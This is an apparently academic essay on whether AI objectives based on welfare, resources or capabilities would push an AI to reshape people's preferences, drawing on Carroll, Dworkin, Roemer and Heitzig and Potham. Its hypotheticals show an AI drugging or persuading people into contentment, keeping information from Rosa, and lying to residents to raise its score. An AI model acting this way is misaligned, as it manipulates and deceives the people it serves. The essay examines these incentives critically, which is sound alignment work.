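Suppose the AI records Rosa's preferences on its first day and counts only those. She likes food, tea and bus trips, and has no interest in doctors because she has long assumed she will never see one. She has 30 units a month and gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit she spends on things she likes, so her welfare is 30. A health visitor then tells her that her cough may be treatable, and she decides to spend 10 units on an appointment. Those 10 units add nothing to her welfare as the AI counts it, so it falls to 20. The AI now has a reason to keep the health visitor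 away, or to talk Rosa out of going.

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and describe a milder case in a cooking video game. A player cares about delivering plates and not about handling onions, although handling one would teach him to enjoy it. A robot that judges outcomes by his initial preferences would therefore block him from picking one up, even when that would raise the team's score. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

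An AI that scores welfare by current preferences has a reason to steer Ana away from her evening classes, because satisfying her would take more resources if she became ambitious. Scoring by initial preferences removes that reason, since her new wants no longer count. But it gives the AI a different reason to keep people's wants from changing, because people with new wants spend time and money on things that don't raise the score. So under both rules, the AI has a reason to protect adaptive preferences that people had from the start.

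The initial rule also doesn't always protect people from being changed. Derek's ambition made him a poet, and as a poet he rates every step of his life at -10. An AI that followed his earlier preferences would keep him a poet, however miserable he became.

The designers could record everyone's preferences again each January. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a person who is already locked in may repeat what she said last time. It would also restore the incentive for an AI that equalizes welfare to change people's preferences. By spending 10 units to treat Ben in December, the AI could lower the need recorded for him in January from 4 units to 1. Updating the record less often would weaken this incentive but tie people to what they used to want.

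They could instead use preferences from before the damage. For Felix, that means the day before his treatment. But Rosa has been poor all her life, so she has never wanted what a person with better chances would want. Asking what she would have wanted without the AI doesn't help either, since she would probably have gone on expecting nothing.

### What people would want if they knew more

The health visitor changed Rosa's mind by telling her something true. That suggests counting the preferences people would have if they were better informed, rather than the ones they have now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this a partial solution and considers extending it to what people would want if they also thought harder about their values. Arneson's theory counts preferences of roughly this kind.

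Counting informed preferences helps whenever a person wants little because she has a false belief. The malnourished women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh did not think of themselves as malnourished. An AI that asked what they would want if they knew would have had to count a preference for clean water. This approach also takes account of preferences that change as people learn, which scoring by initial preferences did not.

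But information would not bring back Felix's love of Burgundy. The AI could tell him everything about wine and about how it had drugged him, and he might be annoyed but still prefer soup. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that informed preferences leave this sort of case unresolved. People's values also change through drift, choice, transformative experiences, and adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A person's informed preferences can differ before and after such a change.

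One response is to combine the preferences a person has at different times, but we would then have to decide how much weight each period gets. If Felix loved Burgundy for 40 years before treatment and will love soup for 40 years after it, weighting each year equally gives a tie. If only future years count, his preference for soup prevails, and the AI can improve his score by treating him sooner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that this approach treats a person as a series of separate selves and ignores what makes them one person.

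Someone also has to decide what counts as being well informed. Philosophers usually describe ideal conditions for forming a preference, such as having all the facts, time to reflect and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves preferences about how to form preferences. Someone might reasonably feel that she finds out what she wants when she is excited or in love. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about "laundered" preferences, from which a theorist has removed biases and other distortions. To say what counts as a distortion, the theorist needs a view about human flourishing or authenticity that does not come from the preferences themselves. They add that laundering can only remove preferences that are obviously distorted. Once we remove Rosa's resignation, we still don't know what she should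 want instead.

A defender could reply that this asks for too much precision, since we don't need a complete theory of ideal conditions to know that Rosa should hear about treatments for her cough. That seems right, and it makes informed preferences a good guide for a doctor. But a powerful AI that stands to save money is harder to trust with the same judgment. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably work out a person's ideal preferences, because we would need to know exactly how her biases distort her answers, and we cannot put her in the ideal state and ask her. If the AI reported that a fully informed Ben would be happy with cheap wine, nobody could check whether that was true.

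### Which changes are permissible?

Franklin and colleagues shift attention from what a person wants to how she came to want it. They distinguish her meta-preferences, which are about what she would like to want, from her "preference-change preferences", which are about how her wants should form. For example, someone might be glad to lose her taste for cigarettes but object to losing it through hypnosis.

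They draw on several accounts of what makes a method unacceptable. According to one, subliminal influence interferes with a person's autonomy because she was unaware of the process and so cannot correctly understand why she has the preference. This account rules out manipulation and deliberately induced addiction but allows people to learn or to work on their own characters. According to another account, influence is manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A further guideline is that influence should serve the interests of the person it affects, not those of whoever exerts it.

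Drugging Felix without asking fails all of these. Suppose the AI instead spends six months arguing for plain food, tells him why it is doing so and makes no false claims. Felix knows what is happening and can think about each argument. If he comes to prefer plain food, he understands why, and many people would say that the new preference is properly his. Yet the AI argued with him because his tastes were expensive. It has the same reason to argue with everyone else who has expensive tastes, and nobody is paying for a campaign in favour of those tastes.

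The guideline about interests could exclude this, since the AI is trying to save money for other people. But the designers would need to know what Felix's interests are. If they measure them by his preferences after the campaign, the campaign served him well, and if they use his earlier preferences, they are back to the initial rule. Felix's views about acceptable methods are also preferences, and the AI could change those first. If he came to see mood drugs as an ordinary convenience, like glasses, he may not object to being offered one.

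The approach has the opposite fault for Rosa. She lowered her expectations without noticing, so on the first account she doesn't properly understand why she wants so little, and perhaps her preferences should not count. But the designers have no earlier, permissible preferences of hers to use instead, as they do with Felix's old love of Burgundy.

The idea of permissible change is therefore more useful as a limit on what the AI may do than as a measure of how well off people are. Designers could forbid secret drugs and subliminal messages no matter what they decided to equalize, but they would still have to decide how much Felix and Rosa should get.

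### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* argues that a system which talks to people for years will inevitably affect what they want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Under its proposal, the AI's goal is a person's well-being over time, which the AI has to estimate and which includes objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Separately, five constraints, which the paper calls "meta-preferences", limit how the AI may change people in pursuing that goal.

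Four of them would do little to protect Felix. Inner coherence requires the AI not to cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her immediate wants and her long-term commitments. Felix used to want wine he couldn't afford without sacrificing other goals, so the treatment may make his preferences more coherent. Reflective endorsement requires that the person not look back on the whole period with too much regret. But the proposal judges this by the preferences Felix has at the end, when he likes soup, so it has the same weakness as the final rule.

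Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to increase the factual errors that shape a person's wants. This is a valuable protection against persuasion by false claims, but a drug that changes how Burgundy tastes needn't give Felix any false beliefs. The remaining constraint of the four requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This might lead the AI to repair Viktor's lift in case he ever wants to go out again. But the more firmly the AI has settled him in his armchair, the less it will doubt that he wants to stay there.

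The limit on the amount of influence does more. It allows a person's preferences to move only so far from a baseline, and it adds up the distance at every step. If $\theta_t$ is her expected preference state at step $t$ with the AI, $\theta^{0}_t$ is her expected state under the baseline, $d$ is the distance between them and $B$ is the influence budget, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(\theta_t,\theta^{0}_t)\le B.$$

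A separate limit caps the distance at any one step. Suppose we describe Ben's preferences only by how much he needs for each unit of welfare, which would stay at 4 units under the baseline, and give the AI a budget of 30 with one step per year. It could hold his need at 3 units for thirty years, or at 1 unit for ten years if the separate limit allowed it. After that, it would have to let his old tastes return. The sum counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, so even a small permanent change eventually uses up the budget.

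This is a real obstacle to preference engineering, but its weakness is the baseline. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, Rosa's baseline is a life of expecting nothing, and a visit that taught her to expect a doctor would use up the budget as fast as a treatment that taught her to expect even less. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and says that intervention may then be needed to preserve their agency. The designers could choose a different baseline for Rosa, such as how she would have developed with enough food and some schooling, but to choose it they must already believe that she should have had those things.

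The proposal is not presented as complete. It does not specify the size of the budget, how to measure distance or which baseline to use, and it includes no experiments. Its main achievement is requiring designers to state these choices where other people can challenge them.

### What a sick person would give up to be well

Economists have developed a measure called equivalent income, which relies on people's preferences but not on how satisfied they are. Marc Fleurbaey has long argued for it, and defended it with Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert in 2015. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with good health and a reference level of other things that money doesn't buy directly, she would consider exactly as good as her present situation.

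Irena has an income of 100 and a chronic illness. She would give up at most 40 of her income to be fully healthy. She therefore regards being ill with 100 as just as good as being healthy with 60, so her equivalent income is 60. Her sister Paula is healthy and also has an income of 100, so Paula's equivalent income is 100. If Irena would give up 40 for her health whatever her income, we can equalize their equivalent incomes by moving 20 from Paula to Irena. Irena then has 120 with her illness, which is equivalent to 80 in full health, and Paula has 80.

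Now suppose the AI cheers Irena up instead of moving any money. Her reported satisfaction rises from 5 out of 10 to 8, the same as Paula's, so an AI that equalized satisfaction would do nothing more. But Irena would still give up 40 to be healthy, so her equivalent income is still 60 and she still has a claim to the transfer.

The measure can do this because it uses only how a person ranks possible lives, not how she feels about her own. Two patients may accept all the same trades of money for health and still report different levels of satisfaction because one expects more from life. The measure would also count Sen's sick man, who no longer longs for health, as deprived, provided he would still give up money to get it.

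It treats ordinary expensive tastes much as an equal division of income does. If Felix and Nora are equally healthy, face the same prices and have 50 each, both have an equivalent income of 50, however badly Felix wants Burgundy, so the AI would gain nothing by making him love soup. Rosa would also count as badly off because of her low income, even if she were perfectly content with it.

The protection fails for things that money doesn't buy directly. Suppose the AI changes Irena so that she no longer cares whether she is healthy. She is as ill as before, but she would not give up anything for a cure, so her equivalent income rises from 60 to 100. This closes the gap between the sisters, though no money has been transferred and Irena has received no medical care. If changing her preference costs 5, it is cheaper than moving 20 from Paula, and it leaves Paula better off than the transfer would.

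An AI that equalizes equivalent incomes would therefore have a reason to change what sick people care about, but no reason to manufacture a good mood. It could do the same to Viktor, who would once have given up part of his pension for a working lift and would now give up nothing. The designers could keep using the 40 that Irena named before the treatment. But Rosa would already have named zero for her cough on the AI's first day.

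## Whether a resource currency rules out engineered contentment

Irena lost her claim when the AI changed how much she would give up for her health. An AI that gave the two sisters equal amounts of money would gain nothing from that change, because its division would not depend on what either of them cares about. Dworkin's version of equal resources does depend on preferences, through the auction prices, the envy test and the insurance that people would have bought, so an AI that can reshape preferences can alter what counts as an equal share.

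### Equal money and what it buys

The crudest division of resources, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Equality* (2017) describes it, gives everyone the same amount of the same things. Felix and Nora would each get half the Burgundy and half the vegetable plot. Changing their tastes with a drug would not alter this division, but neither of them would like it much. Dividing money equally works better because each can buy what they want, and Felix still gets half the money whether or not the AI makes him easier to please.

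But how much his half buys depends on other people. Suppose the castaways' island has 40 bottles of Burgundy. Felix spends all 100 of his clamshells on wine and the other castaways spend 300 between them, so the price is 10 shells and he gets 10 bottles. If the AI makes most of the others lose their taste for wine and they spend only 60, the price falls to 4 and Felix gets 25 bottles. The others spend the 240 shells they save on other things, including garden plots, so Nora gets less land for her money. Everyone still has 100 shells, and nobody prefers anyone else's bundle.

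The AI has to change many people's tastes to move prices like this, and an instruction to keep everyone's shells equal gives it no reason to do so. Reliance on preferences is a more serious weakness when a fair share is defined directly in terms of them.

Dworkin had good reasons for referring to people's convictions. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, pointed out that anyone who wants to equalize resources needs some way to tell whether one bundle is larger than another. The envy test compares bundles by people's own convictions rather than by an official list of goods, but the AI can change those convictions.

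### Two houses

Hanna and Pia inherit two houses, one by the sea and one inland. Each of them values the seaside house at 100 and the inland house at 40. They toss a coin and Hanna gets the seaside house. Pia would rather have it, so the division fails the envy test. If Hanna pays Pia an amount $p$, Hanna's bundle is worth $100-p$ to either of them and Pia's is worth $40+p$. For Pia not to prefer Hanna's bundle, we need

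$$40+p\ge 100-p,\quad\text{so}\quad p\ge 30.$$

For Hanna not to prefer Pia's, we need

$$100-p\ge 40+p,\quad\text{so}\quad p\le 30.$$

Hanna therefore has to pay exactly 30, and each of them then has a bundle worth 70.

Now suppose that before Hanna pays, an AI changes Pia's preferences so that she values the inland house at 100 and the seaside house at 40. Each woman now has the house she prefers, so neither envies the other and the test no longer requires a payment. Pia has the same house she would have had without the AI, but 30 less in money. By her new preferences her position is worth 100, but by her old ones it is worth 40 instead of 70.

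The envy test would also be satisfied if Pia paid Hanna, as long as she paid no more than 30. Pomona College's notes show that the auction itself can also allow more than one equal division. In a class example, two people divide some eggs and wine, and moving one bottle from one to the other still leaves them with equal shares by Dworkin's standard. The notes suggest that this could be convenient, since an equal division is easier to reach if there are many of them. But if the AI chooses among them, it could choose one that is worse for Pia.

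Changing Pia's preferences only partly would also save Hanna money. The least Hanna can pay is half the amount by which Pia prefers the seaside house, so if the AI reduces that preference from 60 to 20, Hanna can pay 10 instead of 30. Hanna would therefore profit from paying for any treatment of Pia that cost less than it saved her, whereas Ana had no reason to want Ben treated under an equal division of money.

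Suppose we equalized the market value of what the two women own and ignored what they want. If the seaside house would sell for 60 more than the inland one, Hanna would owe Pia 30. She would still owe it after the treatment, provided other buyers wanted to live by the sea. To cancel the debt, the AI would have to change the tastes of buyers across the whole housing market, whereas under the envy test it only has to change Pia's.

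### Insurance that nobody would buy

Dworkin's imaginary insurance has the opposite weakness. In the earlier example, one person in a hundred was blind and the average person would have bought 5,000 units of cover. If an AI made everyone indifferent to blindness, nobody would buy this cover, so the government would collect nothing and give blind people nothing.

Treating only the blind would save hardly any money, because they are too few to move the average much. If only blind people stopped minding blindness, and so would have bought no cover, the average cover would fall from 5,000 units to 4,950. If the AI treated half the population, it would fall to 2,500. A blind woman the AI had not treated would then get half as much as before, though she minded being blind as much as ever. Under this scheme, Tiny Tim would not lose his wheelchair because he himself was cheerful, but he could lose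 it if his neighbours stopped caring whether they could walk.

The AI could also leave people's feelings about disability alone and make them more willing to gamble. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka say that the imaginary insurance buyers follow their own values and attitudes to risk. Williams regards this as an advantage over Rawls's approach, which restores people to the level of normal, cooperating citizens. It is hard to say whether infertility puts somebody below that level, but we can ask how much people would pay to insure against it. If an AI had persuaded nearly everyone to be happy without children, however, they would pay almost nothing, and the few who still longed for a child would get almost no help.

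Otsuka doubts that imaginary insurance achieves equality even when nobody has interfered with people's preferences. Someone who could buy only partial cover and then goes blind will still envy people who can see. Otsuka thinks equality of resources requires removing that envy. Dworkin replied that people need only be equally placed before they know how their luck will turn out. Some misfortunes cannot be made up for, so removing all such envy could require enormous sacrifices. Otsuka accepts that the result could be "mutually shared misery".

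Otsuka's version would protect the blind woman from changes in her neighbours' attitudes, since she still envies people who can see. But the AI could then cancel her claim by treating her so that she no longer envies them, which would save almost nothing under Dworkin's version. So the AI could exploit either version by engineering preferences, although it would have to change many more people to exploit Dworkin's.

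### The principle of authenticity

Dworkin can reply with the principle of authenticity from chapter 3 of *Sovereign Virtue*, which requires that people be free to form their preferences and reflect on them before they bring them to the auction. If the AI secretly changed Pia's preferences, the new ones do not meet this condition, so we should go by her old ones, and Hanna still owes her 30. We should also disregard insurance choices that people would make only because an AI had altered their preferences.

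The authenticity principle seems to block engineered contentment by itself, whichever currency the AI uses. Suppose one AI equalizes welfare and another applies the envy test, and neither has to respect authenticity. The first can change Felix so that he needs less money, and the second can change Pia so that nobody owes her any. If we require both AIs to ignore preferences that people did not form freely, neither gains anything from a secret treatment.

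Dworkin could object that the principle is essential to equality of resources. As Clayton explains, Dworkin thought that liberty and equality, properly understood, are parts of the same ideal, and that equal resources require freedom of conscience, expression and association. This makes sense for the auction, because the price of the seaside house is supposed to reflect what other people give up when Hanna has it, and it cannot do that if somebody has tampered with what they want. But a welfare egalitarian can similarly argue that satisfaction shows how well a person's life is going only if the wants are the person's own. Arneson, who wanted to equalize opportunity for welfare, already counted the preferences people would have after calm, informed reflection.

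The envy test does contribute something when the AI asks for permission. Under Cohen's rule for disadvantages that a person could now overcome, Ben lost money by refusing treatment. Pia loses nothing by refusing, because the test considers what she prefers and not what she could come to prefer. Hanna cannot gain by buying her consent either. Judged by her present preferences, Pia needs at least 30 to make up for the payment she would lose, which is all that Hanna hoped to save. (Plain equality of welfare doesn't penalize refusal either, so this is an advantage only over views that give weight to what people could change.)

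Deciding what authenticity rules out is harder. Pia might spend months listening to an AI that argues openly for inland life, reflect on what she hears and change her mind. She would have formed her preferences freely, but Hanna would still be 30 better off. Someone like Rosa, who has been poor all her life, may have been free to reflect but never had much to reflect on.

Dworkin's account of a good life helps a little here. Clayton distinguishes two ways in which Dworkin thought it matters that people identify with their lives. First, a person's activities will not benefit her unless she believes that the life she leads is right for her. Second, it matters that she works out for herself what is worth pursuing. After treatment, Pia sincerely believes that inland life is right for her, but she didn't work this out for herself.

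Even so, Dworkin thought that something imposed on a person could benefit him. One of his examples is a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons and who later accepts that the lessons made his life better. The difference may be that the child can judge the lessons by what he now knows of music, while the AI gave Pia her judgment directly. A slow and skilful treatment, in which she really came to know and enjoy the countryside, would be much more like the piano lessons.

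In his later work, Dworkin also used "authenticity" in a broader sense, to mean living a life that reflects one's own values. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti (2016), in *Equality of resources and the demands of authenticity*, argue that this ideal is in tension with his view that people should bear the costs of their ambitions. They propose a reconciliation that would change what equality of resources requires. Miriam's case suggests why the tension arises. If it matters so much that she lives by her own convictions, it is at least awkward to tell her that she must bear the costs of her dying language herself. So a resource egalitarian who relies on this broader sense of authenticity to stop the AI from altering Miriam's mind may also have to reconsider how much money she should get.

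### Roemer's theorem

The economist John Roemer thought that resources and welfare were much harder to separate than Dworkin supposed. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, Roemer (1986) listed conditions that any method of equalizing resources should meet. He proved that, if we understand resources broadly enough, only the method that makes people equally satisfied meets them all.

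He motivated this with an example in which Andrea and Bob share 12 sacks of corn. Andrea gets 2 units of satisfaction from each sack and Bob gets 1, so if they have 6 sacks each, her satisfaction is 12 and his is 6. A resource egalitarian may see nothing wrong with that. But suppose Bob gets less from his corn because he has a lower level of endorphins, chemicals in the body that affect mood. Endorphins look like a resource, and Andrea has more of them. If we make up for this by giving Bob 8 sacks and Andrea 4, each has a satisfaction of 8.

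Most of the axioms sound harmless. One requires the division to be efficient, so that nobody could be more satisfied unless somebody else became less satisfied. Another requires that nobody end up less satisfied when there are more resources to share. The axiom that causes the trouble is CONRAD, short for "consistent resource allocation across dimension". Roemer (1988), in *Distributing Health*, explains it with the example of a United Nations agency that gives aid to several countries.

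Suppose a rule divides corn and medicine between two people. We then fix each person's share of medicine and apply the rule to the corn alone, counting the satisfaction each person gets from corn given the medicine she already has. CONRAD requires the rule to divide the corn exactly as it did before. The aid agency can therefore hand out goods as they arrive without ever revising its plan. Roemer considered the axiom fairly weak, since his health theorem needs it only when each of the extra goods is useful to a single country.

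CONRAD is stronger than it sounds because Roemer's model records only how much of each good there is and how much satisfaction people get from it, not what the goods are. Bob might enjoy corn less because he lacks endorphins, or because his religion disapproves of it. If the numbers are the same in both cases, he must get the same amount of corn. Similarly, in the health paper, one country has clean water and a corrupt government, another has dirty water and honest officials, and the same aid would save the same number of infants in each. Roemer's rule treats the two countries alike, though he admitted that some people might disagree.

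Once satisfaction is all that counts, equality follows fairly quickly, roughly as follows. Andrea and Bob can at first reach only a limited range of outcomes, which is symmetric between them, and the highest satisfaction level they can share equally is 8. Since there is no relevant difference between them, each should get 8. If they can then reach every outcome that 12 sacks of corn make possible, neither may fall below 8, because more resources should not make anyone less satisfied. But 12 sacks are not enough to raise one of them above 8 without lowering the other. So each must still get 8, which means 4 sacks for Andrea and 8 for Bob.

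If a resource egalitarian had to accept all this, her currency would not rule out engineered contentment and might even give a reason for it. Raising Bob's endorphins would count as giving him a resource. Making Pia like the inland house might count too, and the AI could then claim to have compensated her in a different form.

Scanlon replied that a resource egalitarian should reject CONRAD. The most natural reason to accept it is the belief that satisfaction sums up everything relevant to a just division, which a resource egalitarian denies from the start. She may be persuaded that Bob's endorphins matter without accepting an axiom that covers so many other cases. One good can affect the satisfaction we get from another for ordinary reasons. In Scanlon's example, someone likes certain crackers only with certain kinds of cheese, which does not show that his taste in crackers is itself a resource.

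Roemer concluded, as Scanlon reports, that a theory of justice has to consider which goods people are getting, not that we should equalize welfare. Scanlon thought any defender of equal resources would have agreed with this from the outset. But someone then has to explain why endorphins might count as resources when a liking for inland houses does not.

Scanlon would build the list from interests that people share despite their different preferences, such as food, shelter and education. Education changes what people want, so the list can't exclude everything that changes preferences. Scanlon argued that people want their preferences to stand up to reflection and the facts, but don't think they have a reason to change them whenever doing so would make them more satisfied. That is a good reason to count Pia's schooling, but not her treatment, as a resource.

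Scanlon also wanted institutions to give people a favourable environment for developing their preferences. If this environment counts as a resource, an AI that secretly changes Pia takes a resource from her, even if Hanna still pays the 30. A resource currency would then help rule out engineered contentment. But officials would have to judge how good each person's environment was for forming preferences, which is far harder than counting clamshells and raises the same questions as the principle of authenticity.

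### Misery that nobody chose

An equal division of money avoids these questions by ignoring what anyone wants or feels. In *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005) call equality of income "needs-blind" and defend a compromise that equalizes an index combining resources and welfare.

Suppose such an index adds each person's units of resources to her units of welfare. Ana needs 1 unit of resources for each unit of welfare, Ben needs 4, and they have 100 units of resources to share. The index equalizes their totals by giving Ben about 61.5 units and Ana about 38.5. If the AI then spends 10 units on making Ben as easy to satisfy as Ana, each of them gets 45. Ana gains 6.5 units from the change, compared with 25 under equality of welfare. The compromise therefore weakens the incentive to change Ben, but if nobody changes him, it also gives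 him 18.5 units less than equality of welfare would.

Suppose Lena has the same income as her neighbour but wakes most mornings in despair. She did nothing to cause it and would give up a great deal to be rid of it. Equalizing incomes would give her no extra help, just as it would give none to Cohen's man whose arms hurt when he moves them. Dworkin could reply that people would insure against such despair, but the help she received would then depend on how much everyone else dreads it, and an AI could make them dread it less.

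If Lena has a diagnosable illness, a list of resources could include treatment for it. But if she has no illness and has simply been unhappy for as long as she can remember, the only evidence that she needs more than her neighbour is how she feels and what she would give up to feel better. An AI that divides money equally has no reason to tamper with either, but it will also give her the same income as her neighbour however miserable she is.

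## Whether a capability currency rules out engineered contentment

A capability egalitarian would compare Lena with her neighbour by what each can do. If despair keeps Lena in bed until noon, she can do less than her neighbour and has a claim to help. If she gets up, goes to work and sees her friends anyway, the two may count as equal. An AI acting on this comparison would need a much more exact instruction than "make people's capabilities equal".

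Heitzig and Potham have made the most developed attempt at a capability currency. They proposed an objective for AI in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The objective draws on Sen's capability approach. The AI tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of goals, and gives the most weight to those who have the least power.

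### Counting the goals a person could reach

The AI plans with a model in which the world moves from one state to the next, depending on what it and other people do. A goal is a set of states. Viktor's goal of being at the café, for example, is the set of all states in which he is there. For each goal $g$, the AI works out how likely person $h$ would be to attain it if she had it, with a discount for delay:

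$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ is attained in state } s,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen next, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount between 0 and 1. If everything ends before she attains the goal, $C$ is 0. With a discount of 0.9, a goal she is sure to attain in two steps scores 0.81. A goal she has an even chance of attaining at the next step, and no chance of attaining later, scores 0.45.

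The AI then combines the scores for all her possible goals into her individual power:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_{g}\left(C_h^{g}\right)^{\zeta}.$$

Power is measured in bits. Someone who can surely attain any one of 2 goals has 1 bit, someone with 4 such goals has 2 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit. Each goal's probability of success is raised to an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1, which favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. Four goals that each have a 50% chance of success then contribute a quarter apiece, so they add up to 1 and give the person 0 bits, whereas two certain goals give 1 bit.

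Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. One is that a person's power depends on how many goals she can attain and how likely she is to attain each, but not on which goals they are. Another is that adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing. The logarithm comes from a further axiom, that if two parts of her life don't affect each other, her power over both should be the sum of her power over each. A woman who can choose among 4 jobs and 2 homes has 8 combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits for the jobs and 1 for the homes.

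### Giving most weight to the weakest

The AI combines everyone's power into one figure:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the AI favours people with little power. Suppose $\xi$ is 1, and Ida can attain with certainty any of 8 goals, while Marek, who uses a wheelchair, can attain with certainty any of 2. Then $P$ is $-\log_2(1/8+1/2)$, or about 0.68.

| Change | Ida's goals | Marek's goals | P |
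|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Double Marek's goals | 8 | 4 | 1.42 |
| Double Ida's goals | 16 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Cut Ida's goals to match Marek's | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Leave Marek one goal and give Ida any number | any number | 1 | below 0 |

Doubling Marek's goals raises $P$ by about 0.74, while doubling Ida's raises it by only 0.15. The difference follows from an axiom that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement. But $P$ also rises whenever anybody gains, so it is better than a bare instruction to equalize in that it gives the AI no reason to level Ida down.

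The last row shows the protection that Heitzig and Potham wanted for a person's last choice. In 2025 they set $\xi$ at 1 because nothing given to one other person could then make up for losing that choice. Their later paper generalizes this to any number of other people. If everyone starts with two options, taking away one person's choice is certain to be an overall loss, however much $k$ other people gain, only if $k$ is no more than $2^{\xi}-1$.

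With $\xi$ at 1, that covers one other person. In a village of 100, the AI could take away Ben's only choice and more than make up for it by giving each of his 99 neighbours a third option. To rule this out, $\xi$ would have to be at least about 6.65. So the designers would have to raise $\xi$ as the population grows, or accept that enough small gains can outweigh one person's last choice.

The AI combines present and future values of $P$ into a long-term figure that gives less weight to later power and disfavours large swings and uncertainty. It prefers actions that lead to higher long-term power but doesn't strictly maximize it, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power and think maximizing it would be risky.

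### Viktor's lift again

Suppose Viktor has four possible goals: being at the café, being at the chess club, attending his daughter's wedding and sitting in his armchair. If the lift works, he can attain any of them with certainty, which gives him 2 bits of power, ignoring the discount for delay. If the lift breaks, he can attain only the last, and his power falls to 0 bits.

An evening's conversation that makes Viktor stop caring about chess leaves him with 0 bits, while repairing the lift gives him 2. The AI estimates how likely he would be to reach the chess club if he wanted to go, and after the conversation he still couldn't get down the stairs. Whether he does want to go makes no difference, because the AI adds up goals he might have. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way partly because they think people's goals change and are hard to identify. The AI in their model doesn't form beliefs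 about what anyone actually wants.

The same holds for people who never wanted much. If Rosa has no interest in doctors, the AI still checks whether she could see one if she wanted to, so it does not need a record of what she wanted before poverty lowered her expectations. The measure therefore does not require choosing a baseline, as the attempts to count only some of her preferences did.

### Not rewarded, but not forbidden

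The objective gives the AI no reason to reshape Viktor's desires, but doesn't forbid it from doing so. In the 2026 version, each additional bit of long-term power makes an action $2^{\beta}$ times as likely, where $\beta$ sets how strictly the AI maximizes. If $\beta$ is 5, an action that yields one bit more than another is 32 times as likely. Suppose the AI has repaired the lift and can now either say nothing or talk Viktor out of his love of chess. If neither choice affects what he or anyone else could attain, the AI is equally likely to make either.

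If a treatment uses money or time, that is a reason against it, because the AI could have used them to give people more options. This objection doesn't apply to treatments that use neither, and there may be more of those as the AI becomes more capable.

The gap is wider if power is only a limit on an AI with some other aim. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting the AI assist its user as long as aggregate human power does not fall in the long run. If the lift is already broken, leaving it broken does not reduce Viktor's power. An AI told to equalize satisfaction within that limit could therefore leave the lift broken and begin the evening talks.

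### Changing how people pursue their goals

The measure ignores which goals people have, but it depends on how well they would pursue any goal. Heitzig and Potham model people as imperfect choosers. If a person has $k$ options, each leading to a different goal, her chance of choosing the one she wants is

$$\frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h}+k-1},$$

where a higher $\beta_h$ means that she chooses more reliably. With $\beta_h$ at 2 and 6 options, she gets what she wants about 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. If the AI raises $\beta_h$ to 3, she succeeds 80% of the time and has 1.9 bits, although it has not given her a single new option.

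Heitzig and Potham note in an appendix that an AI would have this incentive if $\beta_h$ varied with a person's circumstances. The AI could respond by explaining her options clearly, letting her sleep, or giving her a drug that makes her pursue whatever she wants without distraction or doubt. The formula does not distinguish among the three. None of them makes her content with less, but the drug would still alter her mind to raise a score.

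The incentive can also benefit people with low expectations. Before the awareness programme in Andhra Pradesh, the malnourished women Nussbaum met might not have known how to press for clean water even if they had wanted it. The programme made them more likely to succeed, so it would count as a gain in power even though it left them less satisfied at first.

A less welcome consequence is that an AI following this objective avoids long menus, because people make more mistakes with them. With $\beta_h$ at 2, a menu of 30 options gives 0.3 bits, compared with 1.1 for a menu of 6. Avoiding long menus may be considerate, but it makes the number of choices a person gets depend on the AI's opinion of her judgment.

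Heitzig and Potham also warn that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose 20 residents could each pay 2,000 to repair Viktor's lift, but none of them pays because each expects the others not to. The AI could tell each of them, falsely, that the other 19 have paid. They would then all pay, and with the lift repaired, everyone in the building could go out more easily. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI itself predicts. They leave open whether some of the behaviour that worries them is undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it raised human power by the AI's own measure.

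### How actual desires can return

A purely goal-neutral assistant could be unhelpful, so a designer might want the AI to pay some attention to what people want. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI learns about people's actual goals and gives more weight to the goals they are more likely to have. This would bring back the incentive to engineer contentment.

Suppose the AI gives weights of 0.4 each to Viktor's goals of being at the café and the chess club, and 0.1 each to the wedding and the armchair. With the lift broken, he can attain only the armchair, so his power is $\log_2 0.1$, or about -3.3 bits. After the evening talks, the AI thinks there is a 97% chance that he wants to be in his armchair. His power rises to almost 0 bits, though he still can't leave the building. Repairing the lift would raise it to exactly 0, so the talks increase his power nearly as much as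 the repair would, and they cost far less.

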